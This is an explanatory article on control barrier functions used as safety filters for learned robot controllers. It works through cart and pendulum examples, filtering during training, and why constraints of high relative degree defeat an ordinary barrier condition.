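# Control barrier functions around learned robot controllers, and the problem of high relative degree

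## What does a control barrier function guarantee?

A control barrier function is a mathematical test for a robot's commands. If every command passes and a few assumptions hold, the robot never leaves a set of states that its designer has chosen as safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys applications to cars, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of robots. The method also suits learned controllers, such as a neural network trained by trial and error, because the test depends only on the robot's state and the proposed command, not on how the controller chose it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes safety filters in general as checking a proposed action, whatever policy it comes from, and modifying it only when the check fails.

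### States, commands and safe sets

The state x of a robot is the list of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, fixes its future motion. For a cart rolling along a straight track towards a wall, these are usually the distance d to the wall and the speed v of approach. The command u is whatever the controller sets directly, for instance a motor force or a speed. Control barrier functions apply to control-affine systems, whose state changes at the rate

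ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x), the drift, is the motion that remains when the command is zero, and g(x) gives the directions in which the command pushes and how strongly. For a boat in a river, the current is the drift, and the propeller acts through g. The drift can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state, but the command must enter linearly, so that doubling it doubles its effect.

A safety function h assigns each state a number that is zero or positive exactly where the stated safety condition holds. For the cart, h = d works. For a robot that must stay out of a circle of radius R around an obstacle, a common choice is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus R². The safe set is the set of states within which the controller must keep the system. In the simplest case it contains every state with h ≥ 0, but it often has to be smaller.

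A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it forever. For a marble rolling in a bowl, friction only removes energy, so the states with no more energy than the marble had at its release form a forward invariant set. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes this from controlled invariance, which requires only that some admissible command can keep the state inside. A traffic lane is controlled invariant for a car with working steering, but it is not forward invariant if the driver stops steering.

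To find out whether h is about to become negative, one needs its rate of change, ḣ. The chain rule splits this rate into two parts:

ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

The two coefficients are Lie derivatives, meaning rates of change of a function along a vector field. If h is the boat's distance from some rocks, L_f h is the rate at which the current alone changes that distance, and L_g h is how much each unit of command adds to the distance's rate of change.

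### From the boundary to the whole set

A continuous trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so Nagumo's theorem places a condition only there. A set of the form h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) gives the original formulation in English. Its basic condition is stated for a closed set, without a function h. It requires that from each point of the set one can find other points of the set, arbitrarily soon afterwards, in very nearly the direction of the flow. This ensures that at least one solution stays inside. To rule out other solutions that escape, Nagumo added a bound on how quickly the flow may vary from place to place.

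The version with h also requires that the gradient of h, the vector of its slopes in each direction, not vanish on the boundary. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives a counterexample with ẋ = −1 and h = x³. At x = 0 the derivative is ḣ = −3x² = 0, so the boundary condition holds, but the state still leaves the set. According to *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), researchers often invoke Nagumo's theorem for conditions that are equivalent to it only under regularity assumptions of this kind.

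A boundary condition is a poor tool for designing a controller, though, even when it is correct. It does not restrict a cart one millimetre from the wall, so the cart may arrive at full speed and then have to stop instantly. Konda and colleagues note that a constraint active only on the boundary can make the controller discontinuous and sensitive to noise and model error.

Instead requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would be safe but needlessly strict, because h could never decrease. A cart three metres from the wall could not move closer, and if it backed away to four metres, it could not return to three. The condition would make every set of the form h ≥ c forward invariant, but the designer wanted this only for c = 0.

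The modern definition allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

The function α is of class K, meaning it is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. It limits how fast h may decrease, and the limit tightens as the state approaches the boundary. At the boundary the limit is zero, which recovers Nagumo's condition. The usual choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0. An extended class K function also takes negative arguments, so the inequality is defined outside the set too.

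A function h is then a control barrier function if, at every state in a region containing the set, some admissible command satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The inequality is linear in u, so a computer can find the nearest command that satisfies it by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, while the robot moves.

Nagumo published the boundary theorem in 1942, and others rediscovered it around 1970. In the 2000s, researchers introduced barrier certificates to prove the safety of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. These certificates required ḣ ≥ 0 away from the boundary as well as on it, and the first "control" version kept that requirement. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) made the relaxed inequality standard for control systems and applied it to adaptive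 cruise control and lane keeping. An earlier variant from the same line of work used functions that grow to infinity at the boundary, and the word "barrier" fits these best. A function that reaches zero there is easier to handle on a computer and remains defined if the robot ends up outside the safe set.

### A cart that obeys speed commands

Suppose the cart's command is its speed of approach, and that it takes up any commanded speed at once. The state is then just d, with ḋ = −u. Taking h = d gives L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1, so ḣ = −u. With α(h) = γh the barrier condition reads −u ≥ −γd, or

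u ≤ γd.

The permitted speed towards the wall is γ times the remaining distance. Suppose γ is 1 per second and a learned controller commands a steady 1 m/s from two metres away. The command is unchanged for the first second. From one metre onwards the condition slows the cart, and the distance shrinks as e^(−t). Three seconds later the cart is still about 5 cm from the wall. With γ = 5 per second, the correction would begin only at 20 cm and the slowdown would be more abrupt.

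The command u = 0 passes for every d ≥ 0, so h = d is a control barrier function for this cart, whatever the value of γ. The cart is an unusually easy case. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls such systems passively safe because they stand still without a command, which is safe as long as the obstacles do not move. Simple geometric limits would also prevent collisions here. Kim objects that some published demonstrations of safe robot policies use only systems like this one, while the accompanying theory is stated for robots with inertia.

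### The theorem and what it assumes

The main result, as Ames and colleagues state it in their overview, is that if h is a control barrier function and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, then any Lipschitz continuous controller whose commands satisfy the inequality makes the set h ≥ 0 forward invariant. Lipschitz continuity limits how much the command can change for a small change in the state, which ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution from each starting point. The theorem also assumes that f and g describe the real robot and that the robot starts inside the set. Strictly, the guarantee lasts only as long as the solution exists, and the barrier condition does not stop other parts of the state from growing to infinity in finite time.

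Why the inequality suffices is easiest to see for α(h) = γh. Multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate:

d/dt [e^(γt) h] = e^(γt)(ḣ + γh) ≥ 0.

The product e^(γt)h(t) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). If h starts at or above zero, it therefore stays at or above zero. For a general α, we compare h with the solution w of the scalar equation ẇ = −α(w) that starts from the same value. Since α(0) = 0, a solution w that starts at or above zero never falls below zero, and h stays at or above w. This argument uses an equation in only one variable, however many joints the robot has.

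The comparison argument requires the barrier inequality to hold on both sides of the boundary. In the earlier counterexample, with ẋ = −1 and h = x³, ḣ = −3h^(2/3) inside the set. This satisfies the inequality with equality for the class K function α(h) = 3h^(2/3), yet the state leaves the set. The inequality fails just outside. Konda and colleagues prove that the gradient assumption is unnecessary if the inequality holds throughout an open region around the set. Cohen and colleagues add that the closed-loop dynamics then need not be Lipschitz either. A designer who checks the inequality only inside the set needs both assumptions.

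Checking the inequality outside the set also helps bring the state back. When h is negative, −α(h) is positive, so the inequality forces h to rise. Suppose d measures the distance to a line painted in front of the wall, and a disturbance has pushed the cart 10 cm over it. With γ = 2 per second, the condition u ≤ γd now requires the cart to back away at 0.2 m/s or more. After one second it is at most 1.4 cm over the line. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves this attraction by using −h outside the set as a measure of how far the state has strayed, and showing that the measure keeps falling. The proof requires either that the set be compact (closed and bounded) or that every solution exist for all time. The attraction matters because noise and model errors do push robots over boundaries. The theorem guarantees that the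 state approaches the set over time, but not that it returns by any deadline.

A forward invariant set need not attract states that start outside it. For ẋ = x, the set x ≥ 0 is forward invariant, but any state that starts below zero moves away from it. With h = x, no extended class K function can satisfy the inequality at those states.

The converse also holds for compact sets whose boundary meets the gradient condition. Ames and colleagues prove that if any suitable controller makes such a set forward invariant, then h is a control barrier function on it, so the barrier inequality does not rule out sets that a different controller could hold. Their proof builds α from the controller that makes the set invariant. For each level r, it takes the fastest rate at which h falls over all states with h between 0 and r. This rate is finite because the set is compact, and by Nagumo's theorem it is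 not positive at r = 0. Any class K function lying above the resulting curve can serve as α.

On unbounded sets the converse can fail. Ames and colleagues construct a system in the plane with ḣ = x₁h + 1. On the boundary, where h = 0, this gives ḣ = 1, so the flow points inwards and the set is forward invariant. But along any curve h = r > 0, ḣ tends to minus infinity as x₁ does, so no function α can bound how fast h falls at that level.

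### A safety condition is only a candidate

The guarantee requires a valid h, and finding one is the hard part. The function obtained by writing down "keep d ≥ 0" is not yet a control barrier function. Kim calls it a candidate until someone has shown that a passing command exists at every state of the claimed safe set, under the robot's true command limits. Without that step, the theorem implies little more than that the robot is safe if a safe controller exists.

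If the cart's motor commands force instead of speed, the cart can satisfy d ≥ 0 and still be unable to stop before the wall. For example, if it is one centimetre away and approaching at 5 m/s, no ordinary brake could stop it in time. (The force also does not appear in ḣ, a difficulty known as high relative degree.) Kim gives the extreme case of a vehicle at the wall, moving into it at the speed of light. The vehicle still satisfies the geometric condition at that instant, but no bounded acceleration can prevent the collision. This problem is common. *SafeSpace* (2026), a paper on robots with limited commands, states that the constraint set a task prescribes is generally not controlled invariant by default.

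The safe set therefore has to be a part of the constraint set from which the robot can still avoid violating the constraints. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) writes the required function as the distance to the obstacles minus a nonnegative correction that accounts for the robot's dynamics. The size of the correction depends on the robot's speed and orientation, what its motors can do, and how the obstacles move.

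A candidate barrier function can also fail on a set that the system is able to stay inside. Lin and colleagues consider ẋ = νx(1 − x²) + xu with ν > 0, a command limited to |u| ≤ ν/4, and the set −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The command can push the state back inside at either end, so the set is controlled invariant. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = νh/2, some command satisfies the barrier condition at every point in the set. With α(h) = νh/4, no command does at x = 0.7, for instance, because the drift towards the boundary is stronger than the command can offset, and h falls faster than the smaller α allows. Choosing a different α or h fixes this failure, but if no command can keep the state in the set, the set must be redrawn or the robot made stronger.

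The guarantee depends on the sign of a valid h, and the size of h is not a safety margin. For the speed-commanded cart, d and e^d − 1 are both control barrier functions for the same safe set, but three metres from the wall the first equals 3 and the second about 19. Lin and colleagues prove that one can arbitrarily change the values and gradients of a valid h at any finite number of interior states and still have a valid function for the same set. If engineers train a controller with a reward that grows with h, the reward can therefore be higher for a state closer to the boundary than for one farther away.

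## How does a barrier correct a learned controller while the robot is running?

A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the motors. It replaces any proposed command that fails the barrier condition with the nearest command that passes. Engineers can add the filter to a finished controller, keep it active while the controller learns, or build it into the controller's neural network as the last layer. The calculation at each instant is the same in all three cases.

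### One control cycle

Each cycle starts with a measurement of the state x. From it the policy, the learned function that turns states into commands, computes a proposed command u_des. The filter uses the same measurement to evaluate h(x), L_f h(x) and L_g h(x), and for the two Lie derivatives it also needs the model f and g. These values fix the barrier condition for the current instant. The filter then solves a quadratic program:

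minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The motors receive the solution, and the next cycle starts from a new measurement.

In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues define an ideal filter that makes the smallest total change to the commands over all future time. No robot can compute it, because the commands that a human driver or an exploring policy will propose later are unknown. The quadratic program instead minimises only the change at the present instant, so it may make a small change now that leads to a larger one later.

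A cruder filter passes the learned controller's commands through unchanged until the state reaches the boundary of the safe set, then switches to a backup controller. Wabersich and colleagues simulated one on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a motorised pivot, while the desired torque jumped between its extremes for six seconds. The pendulum stayed within its limits, but near the boundary the torque switched rapidly between the two controllers' commands. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, warn of this chatter whenever a policy keeps issuing commands that would take the system out of the safe set. The barrier condition largely avoids it by restricting the commands gradually as the state approaches the boundary.

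### The solution for a single constraint

With one barrier condition and no limits on the command, the program's solution is a one-line formula. If a is L_g h(x), written as a vector with one entry per component of the command u, and b is −α(h(x)) − L_f h(x), the condition becomes a·u ≥ b. The permitted commands therefore lie on one side of a flat surface in the space of commands.

If a·u_des ≥ b, the proposal passes and the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted command lies on the surface itself, where a·u = b. Any change at right angles to a adds to the cost without altering a·u, so the whole correction must point along a. Setting u = u_des + λa and substituting gives λ = (b − a·u_des)/‖a‖². Both cases together are

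u = u_des + a · max(0, b − a·u_des)/‖a‖².

The bracketed maximum is the amount by which the proposal fails the test. A proposal that fails narrowly therefore gets a small correction.

Suppose the speed-commanded cart is two metres from the wall, γ = 1 per second, and the policy outputs 3 m/s. Then h = 2, L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1, so a = −1 and b = −2. The policy's output gives a·u_des = −3, which is 1 less than b. The correction is therefore 1 times a, or −1 m/s, and the cart moves at 2 m/s. An output of 1.5 m/s would have passed unchanged.

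In two dimensions, the filter removes only the part of a command that violates the constraint. If a robot that accepts velocity commands is half a metre from an obstacle to its east, the same γ permits an approach speed of 0.5 m/s. The filter therefore changes a command of 2 m/s east and 1 m/s north to 0.5 m/s east and 1 m/s north.

The formula divides by ‖a‖², so it fails where a = 0. For the force-commanded cart, a = 0 at every state, and the next section covers this case. When several constraints apply at once, a numerical solver usually replaces the formula.

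### Why the policy can remain a black box

The program's output satisfies the barrier inequality for any u_des. The formal definition by Wabersich and colleagues requires the condition to hold for every state and every desired command. A robot controlled by a network with random weights gets the same protection as one controlled by a well-trained network, although it will accomplish little.

Hsu and colleagues describe the result as a separation of safety from performance. One team can design the filter without knowing the task, and another can train the policy without regard to safety. They show that this division does not reduce performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks only commands that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. Barrier filters are rarely that permissive, because a hand-made h often describes a smaller set and α slows the robot before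 it reaches even that set's boundary.

The guarantee requires a valid h, an accurate model, a correct measurement of the state, and a program that has a solution. If a sensor reports three metres when the cart is two metres from the wall, the filter passes the request for 3 m/s with no indication of an error. Motor limits can leave the program with no solution, which a later section discusses.

Even when a solution exists, it may be hard to find in time. When engineers model a robot in discrete time steps, the constraint applies to the value of h at the next state, which can depend on the command in a complicated way. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the program is then usually non-convex, so a solver may be slow or return a poor solution. They instead learn a function of the state and the command together, and restrict it to a quadratic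 form in the command so that the program stays easy to solve. Because the learned function is only approximate, small errors could invalidate the safe set. He and colleagues therefore train against tightened constraints, which preserves the guarantee if the errors are small enough.

### Keeping the filter on during learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy by trying commands and making the ones that earn more reward more likely. Early policies are poor and explore partly at random, so a real robot could break before it has learned anything. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) presented the first algorithm to combine barrier filters with model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from experience without a model of the robot.

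Placing the filter after the policy protects the robot but interferes with learning. Suppose the policy steers a car toward an obstacle and the filter steers it away. The reward comes from the detour, but the algorithm updates the policy as if it came from the command to collide. Cheng and colleagues therefore add the filter's earlier corrections to the policy's output and let the current filter correct the sum, so each update starts from roughly what the robot last did. Recomputing every old correction would be too slow, so a second neural network approximates their total. Errors in that network do not weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter's quadratic program still runs last.

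They tested the method in simulation with two standard learning algorithms. In the first task, an inverted pendulum had to stay within one radian of upright, while the filter's nominal model overstated both its mass and its length by 40 percent. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, estimated the remaining error from data. Both algorithms severely violated the limit without the filter, but with it the pendulum never left the permitted range during training. The first filtered policy kept the pendulum close to the edge of the range, because the filter made only the smallest correction needed for safety. By the end of training, the filter had stopped intervening.

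The other task was to drive the fourth of five cars in a line, with a required gap of two metres. No filtered run violated the gap, while almost all unfiltered runs had collisions, even late in training. One of the two algorithms never found a good driving policy, with or without the filter, but with the filter the car still kept the required gap throughout.

The guarantee in these experiments holds with a chosen probability and assumes that a valid safe set is given. If no command satisfies the condition, a slack variable lets the program violate it with a very large penalty. The filter then still returns a command, but it can only keep the state within a somewhat larger set.

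### Training through the filter

An engineer can also treat the quadratic program as the last layer of the policy's neural network. Training then adjusts the network's weights according to how they affect the robot's filtered behaviour, which requires the derivative of the filter's output with respect to its input.

The single-constraint formula gives this derivative. When the filter leaves the proposal unchanged, the training signal also passes through unchanged. When the filter intervenes, the component of the signal along a is removed. For the cart at two metres, requests for 3 and 4 m/s both produce 2 m/s, so training on the cart's motion does not push the network to lower its request there unless the designer adds a separate penalty for corrections.

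With many constraints, the exact derivative requires solving a large system of linear equations at every time step of every simulated trajectory. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, say that this computation had typically limited earlier work to 16 or fewer state variables. Their method splits the program into simple projections, repeats them until the answer settles, and differentiates only the last repetition. In effect, this replaces a matrix inverse that is slow to compute with the identity matrix. They prove that, under several assumptions about the problem, following the resulting approximate gradient still reduces the training loss.

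The largest test had 100 simulated quadcopters, with 1,200 state variables and 400 commands. Training with approximate derivatives used about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, while two ways of computing more exact derivatives exceeded the 16-gigabyte limit. The approximation loses some accuracy. In every smaller problem where the standard differentiable layer worked, it produced policies with a lower terminal cost, the penalty for where the robots end up, than the approximation did. With six robots that accept acceleration commands, for example, the terminal cost was about 0.0006 for the standard layer and 0.013 for the approximation. The filter remains part of the controller after training, so the safety condition does not depend on how well the network has learned.

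### Can the filter come off after training?

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy can learn the barrier condition during training and then run safely without a filter. Their method filters every command in simulation and adds penalties to the reward. One penalty equals the amount by which the policy's proposed command violates the barrier condition, and another grows with the distance between the proposed and filtered commands. The policy loses reward whenever the filter changes a command, so it still receives the training signal that filtering alone would remove.

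They use the closed-form solution because thousands of simulated robots run in parallel and each needs a correction at every step. Since the simulator advances in steps of length Δt, they also prove a discrete-time version of the barrier bound for robots that follow velocity commands exactly. With α(h) = γh, the value of h after k steps is at least (1 − γΔt)^k times its initial value, minus an error that vanishes as the steps become shorter.

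To separate the effects of the filter and the reward, Yang and colleagues trained four policies to steer a point robot past obstacles to a goal. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which each policy succeeded.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Safety reward | – | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
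| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one, because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Adding the safety reward largely fixed this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both from 1.0 to 7.3 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy no longer needs a filter, at least where a collision would be serious.

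Without a runtime filter, most of the benefit seems to have come from the safety reward. The gap between 91.9 and 92.7 percent is within the sampling error of 1,000 trials. Filtering during training mattered more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. In unfiltered tests with these disturbances, the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward succeeded 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.6 percent for the policy trained with only the reward.

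They also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and transferred them from simulation without further training. One barrier acted on the robot's walking velocity to avoid obstacles, and another kept the swinging foot from striking the next stair. Without a runtime filter, the robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command directed it toward them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms. These demonstrations were individual runs and do not establish a failure rate.

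Yang and colleagues give two reasons for removing the filter: limited onboard computing and noisy estimates of the state. Limited computing is a weak reason when there is only one constraint, since their formula then needs only a few multiplications. Noise is a better reason, because a filter given the wrong position computes a wrong correction. The policy depends on the same sensors, but it was trained on noisy inputs. This training makes it more robust but doesn't guarantee invariance.

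### Correcting the action or the observation

If bad sensor data are the main danger, a filter might help more at the policy's input than at its output. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared the two placements for small drones that navigate by satellite. In their simulation, about 65 drones per episode fly along crossing and merging routes. Once a second, a learned policy tells each drone to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. A near-collision occurs when two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

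The policy had learned with accurate positions, and Zongo and Wei did not retrain it. In the tests, an adversary hid danger as well as possible by shifting the reported positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and the reported speeds by up to 2 m/s. A degradation level between 0 and 1 scaled these errors.

Both filters first compute the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reports, for an assumed maximum level of degradation. The action filter uses a barrier that combines the distance between two drones with the rate at which they approach each other. It predicts the barrier's value one second ahead for each of the three possible actions, then selects the action closest to the policy's choice among those that pass. The observation filter gives the worst-case situation to the policy as input and leaves the resulting action unchanged.

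Over 100 episodes per setting, the action filter made no measurable difference to the number of near-collisions. The observation filter, with an assumed maximum degradation of 0.7, reduced near-collisions from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per episode and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres. With accurate satellite data, however, near-collisions increased from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, apparently because the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist. The size of that increase is uncertain because it is only a rise from about two events to eight.

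Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to time horizons. The barrier test looks one second ahead, whereas the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, so overriding one action can spoil the sequence. In support of this, they found that giving the approach rate a very large weight in the barrier made the action filter do worse than no filter but barely affected the observation filter.

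The action filter almost always found an action that passed its check, so a lack of such actions does not explain the result. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the data, the filter overrode nearly every decision at low degradation levels and still did not improve safety. One weakness is that its prediction treats the other drone's speed as constant, although that drone follows the same policy and may change speed in the same second. When the prediction is wrong, the barrier condition computed from it does not guarantee safety.

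The experiment is therefore evidence against this hand-designed barrier with three coarse actions, but much weaker evidence against action filters in general. Zongo and Wei acknowledge this and note that barriers trained together with the policy have worked better elsewhere. They also see a provable constraint on the action as an advantage where regulators require one. The observation filter does not provide such a proof, because it relies on the policy to respond well to the danger it signals.

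### Places where a filtered robot gets stuck

A filter can maintain its safety guarantee and still prevent a robot from completing its task. For example, a robot standing still in front of an obstacle satisfies forward invariance.

Suppose a robot accepts velocity commands and its policy drives it straight towards a goal. A round obstacle of radius one metre is in the way, centred two metres from the goal. At the point of the obstacle farthest from the goal, the requested velocity points directly into the obstacle, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. This is an unwanted equilibrium, a resting point the policy alone would not have produced.

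For this policy the equilibrium is unstable. If the robot is slightly to one side, part of the requested velocity runs along the obstacle's edge. The filter leaves that part unchanged, so the robot slides round the obstacle and reaches the goal. But if the policy corrects sideways errors more than three times as strongly as it closes the remaining distance, that part of the velocity moves the robot back towards the equilibrium from either side. The equilibrium is then stable, and robots from a region of starting positions end up there.

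Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, add that filtering can produce endless loops or trajectories that run off to infinity, even when the unfiltered controller reaches its goal from every starting state. To address this, they keep h fixed and tune the controller's gains together with two parts of the filter: the slope of α and the weights that the quadratic program gives to changes in different commands. The weights change the direction of the correction from a to G⁻¹a, where G is the matrix of weights.

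The method simulates filtered trajectories from many starting points and penalises distance from the goal, both along the way and at the end. Each update also keeps the unfiltered controller stable, provided that it was stable at the start. Chen and colleagues tested this on a point robot in the plane:

- Inside a circular safe region, the initial controller produced two unwanted equilibria on the boundary, one of them stable. After training they observed none.
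- With one round obstacle, the initial controller had a stable equilibrium on the obstacle's edge. After training, all the simulated trajectories reached the goal.
- With five elliptical obstacles in a box, there were three stable unwanted equilibria and one unstable one. After training, only unstable ones remained.

For a linear controller and a single round obstacle, no tuning can remove the last unwanted equilibrium. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, but from some points in between it does neither. The best outcome is a single unstable equilibrium, since a small disturbance can move the robot away from it. The optimisation encourages this outcome but does not guarantee it, and so far the method covers only linear systems with linear controllers. Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear controllers, which include neural network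 policies, to future work.

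## What is relative degree, and why does a high one defeat an ordinary barrier?

The cart in the examples so far takes up any commanded speed at once. A real cart has inertia, so its motor and brakes change the speed gradually. Let the command u now be the cart's acceleration towards the wall, with negative values for braking. The state then consists of the distance d and the speed v, and the equations of motion are

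ḋ = −v, v̇ = u.

The safety function h = d now has the derivative ḣ = −v, which contains no command. An ordinary safety filter tests ḣ, so its test gives the same result for every command.

### Counting derivatives

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate h along the robot's motion before the command u appears. It is 1 for the speed-commanded cart, where ḣ = −u, and 2 for the acceleration-commanded cart, where ḣ = −v and ḧ = −v̇ = −u.

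Lie derivatives turn this count into a formula. If L_g h = 0 throughout a region, the command has no effect on ḣ there, and ḣ = L_f h. Differentiating once more gives

ḧ = L_f²h + (L_gL_f h)u,

where L_f²h is the Lie derivative along the drift, taken twice. If L_gL_f h is zero as well, one differentiates again. By the definition that Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints*, use, h has relative degree r at a state if

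L_gL_f^i h = 0 for i = 0, …, r − 2, and L_gL_f^(r−1) h ≠ 0.

With the cart's state written as (d, v), the drift is (−v, 0) and the input direction is (0, 1). This gives L_g h = 0, L_f h = −v and L_gL_f h = −1, so r = 2.

### Either every command passes or none does

With α(h) = γh, the ordinary barrier condition for the new cart is −v ≥ −γd, or

v ≤ γd.

Suppose γ = 1 per second and a cart is approaching a wall at 3 m/s. The condition depends only on the cart's state, but the filter can choose only the command. Five metres from the wall, the condition is 3 ≤ 5, which holds for every command, so the filter allows even full acceleration towards the wall. One metre from the wall, the condition is 3 ≤ 1, which fails for every command, including emergency braking.

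One failure leads to the other. Suppose the policy accelerates the cart at 4 m/s² from five metres away. The filter does not change this command for about 0.27 seconds, by which time the cart is 4.06 metres from the wall and moving at 4.06 m/s. From then on the quadratic program has no solution. Braking at slightly more than 2 m/s² would still stop the cart in time, but nothing in the program favours braking.

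A slack variable, which Cheng and colleagues used to keep their program solvable, does not help here. Every command violates the condition by the same amount, v − γd, and so incurs the same penalty. The program then minimises the only other term in the objective, the change to the policy's proposal, by returning the proposal unaltered. The solver finds a valid solution at every step, but the cart still accelerates into the wall.

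A different α does not help either. With γ = 5 per second, the condition would allow every command until the cart, moving at 3 m/s, was 60 centimetres from the wall, and stopping from there takes a deceleration of 7.5 m/s². Every class K function has α(0) = 0, so the condition always requires v ≤ 0 at the wall. Ong and colleagues give the general test that wherever L_g h = 0, the drift alone must satisfy L_f h ≥ −α(h). So if L_g h is zero everywhere, h can be a control barrier function only for a robot that would stay safe under any command.

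Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, show the same failure in a simplified cruise control problem, where a car controls its own acceleration and must stay at least a fixed distance behind another car driving at constant speed. The barrier condition contains the gap and the difference in speed, but the coefficient of the command is zero, so they cannot build the usual optimisation on it. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, who also use a wall as their example, write that the missing command leaves the set of safe commands empty. The set is empty only where the barrier condition fails. Where the condition holds, the set contains every command, which is arguably more dangerous because no solver error warns the engineer.

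### Why robots have this problem

A brake changes the cart's speed, which then changes its position over time. An extra 1 m/s² of braking leaves the cart 0.05 millimetres farther from the wall after 10 milliseconds, 5 millimetres after 100 milliseconds and half a metre after one second. In general, the effect of a small change in the command grows at first like t^r, where r is the relative degree and t is how long the change has lasted. The ordinary barrier condition constrains the barrier function's current rate of change, which the command cannot immediately affect when r ≥ 2.

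Most robots work like the cart. *Control Barrier Functions for Mechanical Systems* (Shaw Cortez, Oetomo and colleagues, 2019) describes them as typically second-order systems that engineers control through forces or torques, while many of the constraints are on position. According to Ames and colleagues, most safety constraints for robots do not have relative degree 1. In one of their examples, a walking robot must land its feet on stepping stones. The controller keeps the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another so that it lands on the stone. Both safety functions depend on the foot's position and have relative degree 2.

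Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback*, add that relative degree helps formalise why the safe set may have to be smaller than the constraint set. The speed-commanded cart can safely be in any state with d ≥ 0 because it stops instantly, whereas a cart with inertia needs room to brake.

*Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025) compares the relative degrees of common safety conditions for robot arms under two kinds of command. In the table below, a singularity is a pose in which the arm's hand cannot move in at least one direction.

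| Safety condition | Velocity commands | Torque commands |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position limit | 1 | 2 |
| Collision avoidance | 1 | 2 |
| Singularity avoidance | 1 | 2 |
| Joint velocity limit | direct limit on the command | 1 |
| Joint torque limit | – | direct limit on the command |

Earlier work on arms often treated velocity as the control input, as in the velocity column, and assumed that a lower-level controller would follow the velocity commands. Morton and Pavone object that this assumption fails during fast movements. It also rules out compliant control, in which the arm yields when something pushes against it.

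A motor's dynamics can raise the relative degree further. Suppose the cart's motor takes time to build up force, so that the acceleration a follows the command u according to ȧ = (u − a)/T, with time constant T. The command then first appears in the third derivative of d. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) gives the general rule that dynamics placed between the controller and the robot raise the relative degree of each safety constraint by their own relative degree, which is 1 for a simple lag like this one.

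A joint with a spring between the motor and the link is harder still. The motor's torque affects the second derivative of the motor's angle, and that angle affects the second derivative of the link's angle through the spring. The torque therefore first appears in the fourth derivative of the link's angle. *High-Relative Degree Stochastic Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2020) treats a two-link pendulum with such joints as a system of relative degree 4. *Safe Learning-Based Control of Elastic Joint Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2022) uses safety functions with continuous derivatives up to the fourth order. Its controller must obtain those derivatives from only an approximate model of the robot.

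Every real motor has some lag, so engineers have to decide which delays to leave out of the model. A motor that reaches full force within a millisecond can probably count as instantaneous on a cart that needs a second to stop.

### Commands that enter at different derivatives

A robot with several commands may not have a single relative degree that describes them all. In *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple Control Inputs*, Xiao, Cassandras and colleagues (2022) consider a wheeled robot that has to keep its distance from a point. Its two commands are the driving force and the angular acceleration. The force appears in the second derivative of the distance. The angular acceleration appears only in the third, because it must change the rate of turning and then the heading before it affects the direction of travel. Xiao and colleagues therefore assign the safety function a relative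 degree set, {2, 3}. Ong and colleagues call this mixed-input relative degree.

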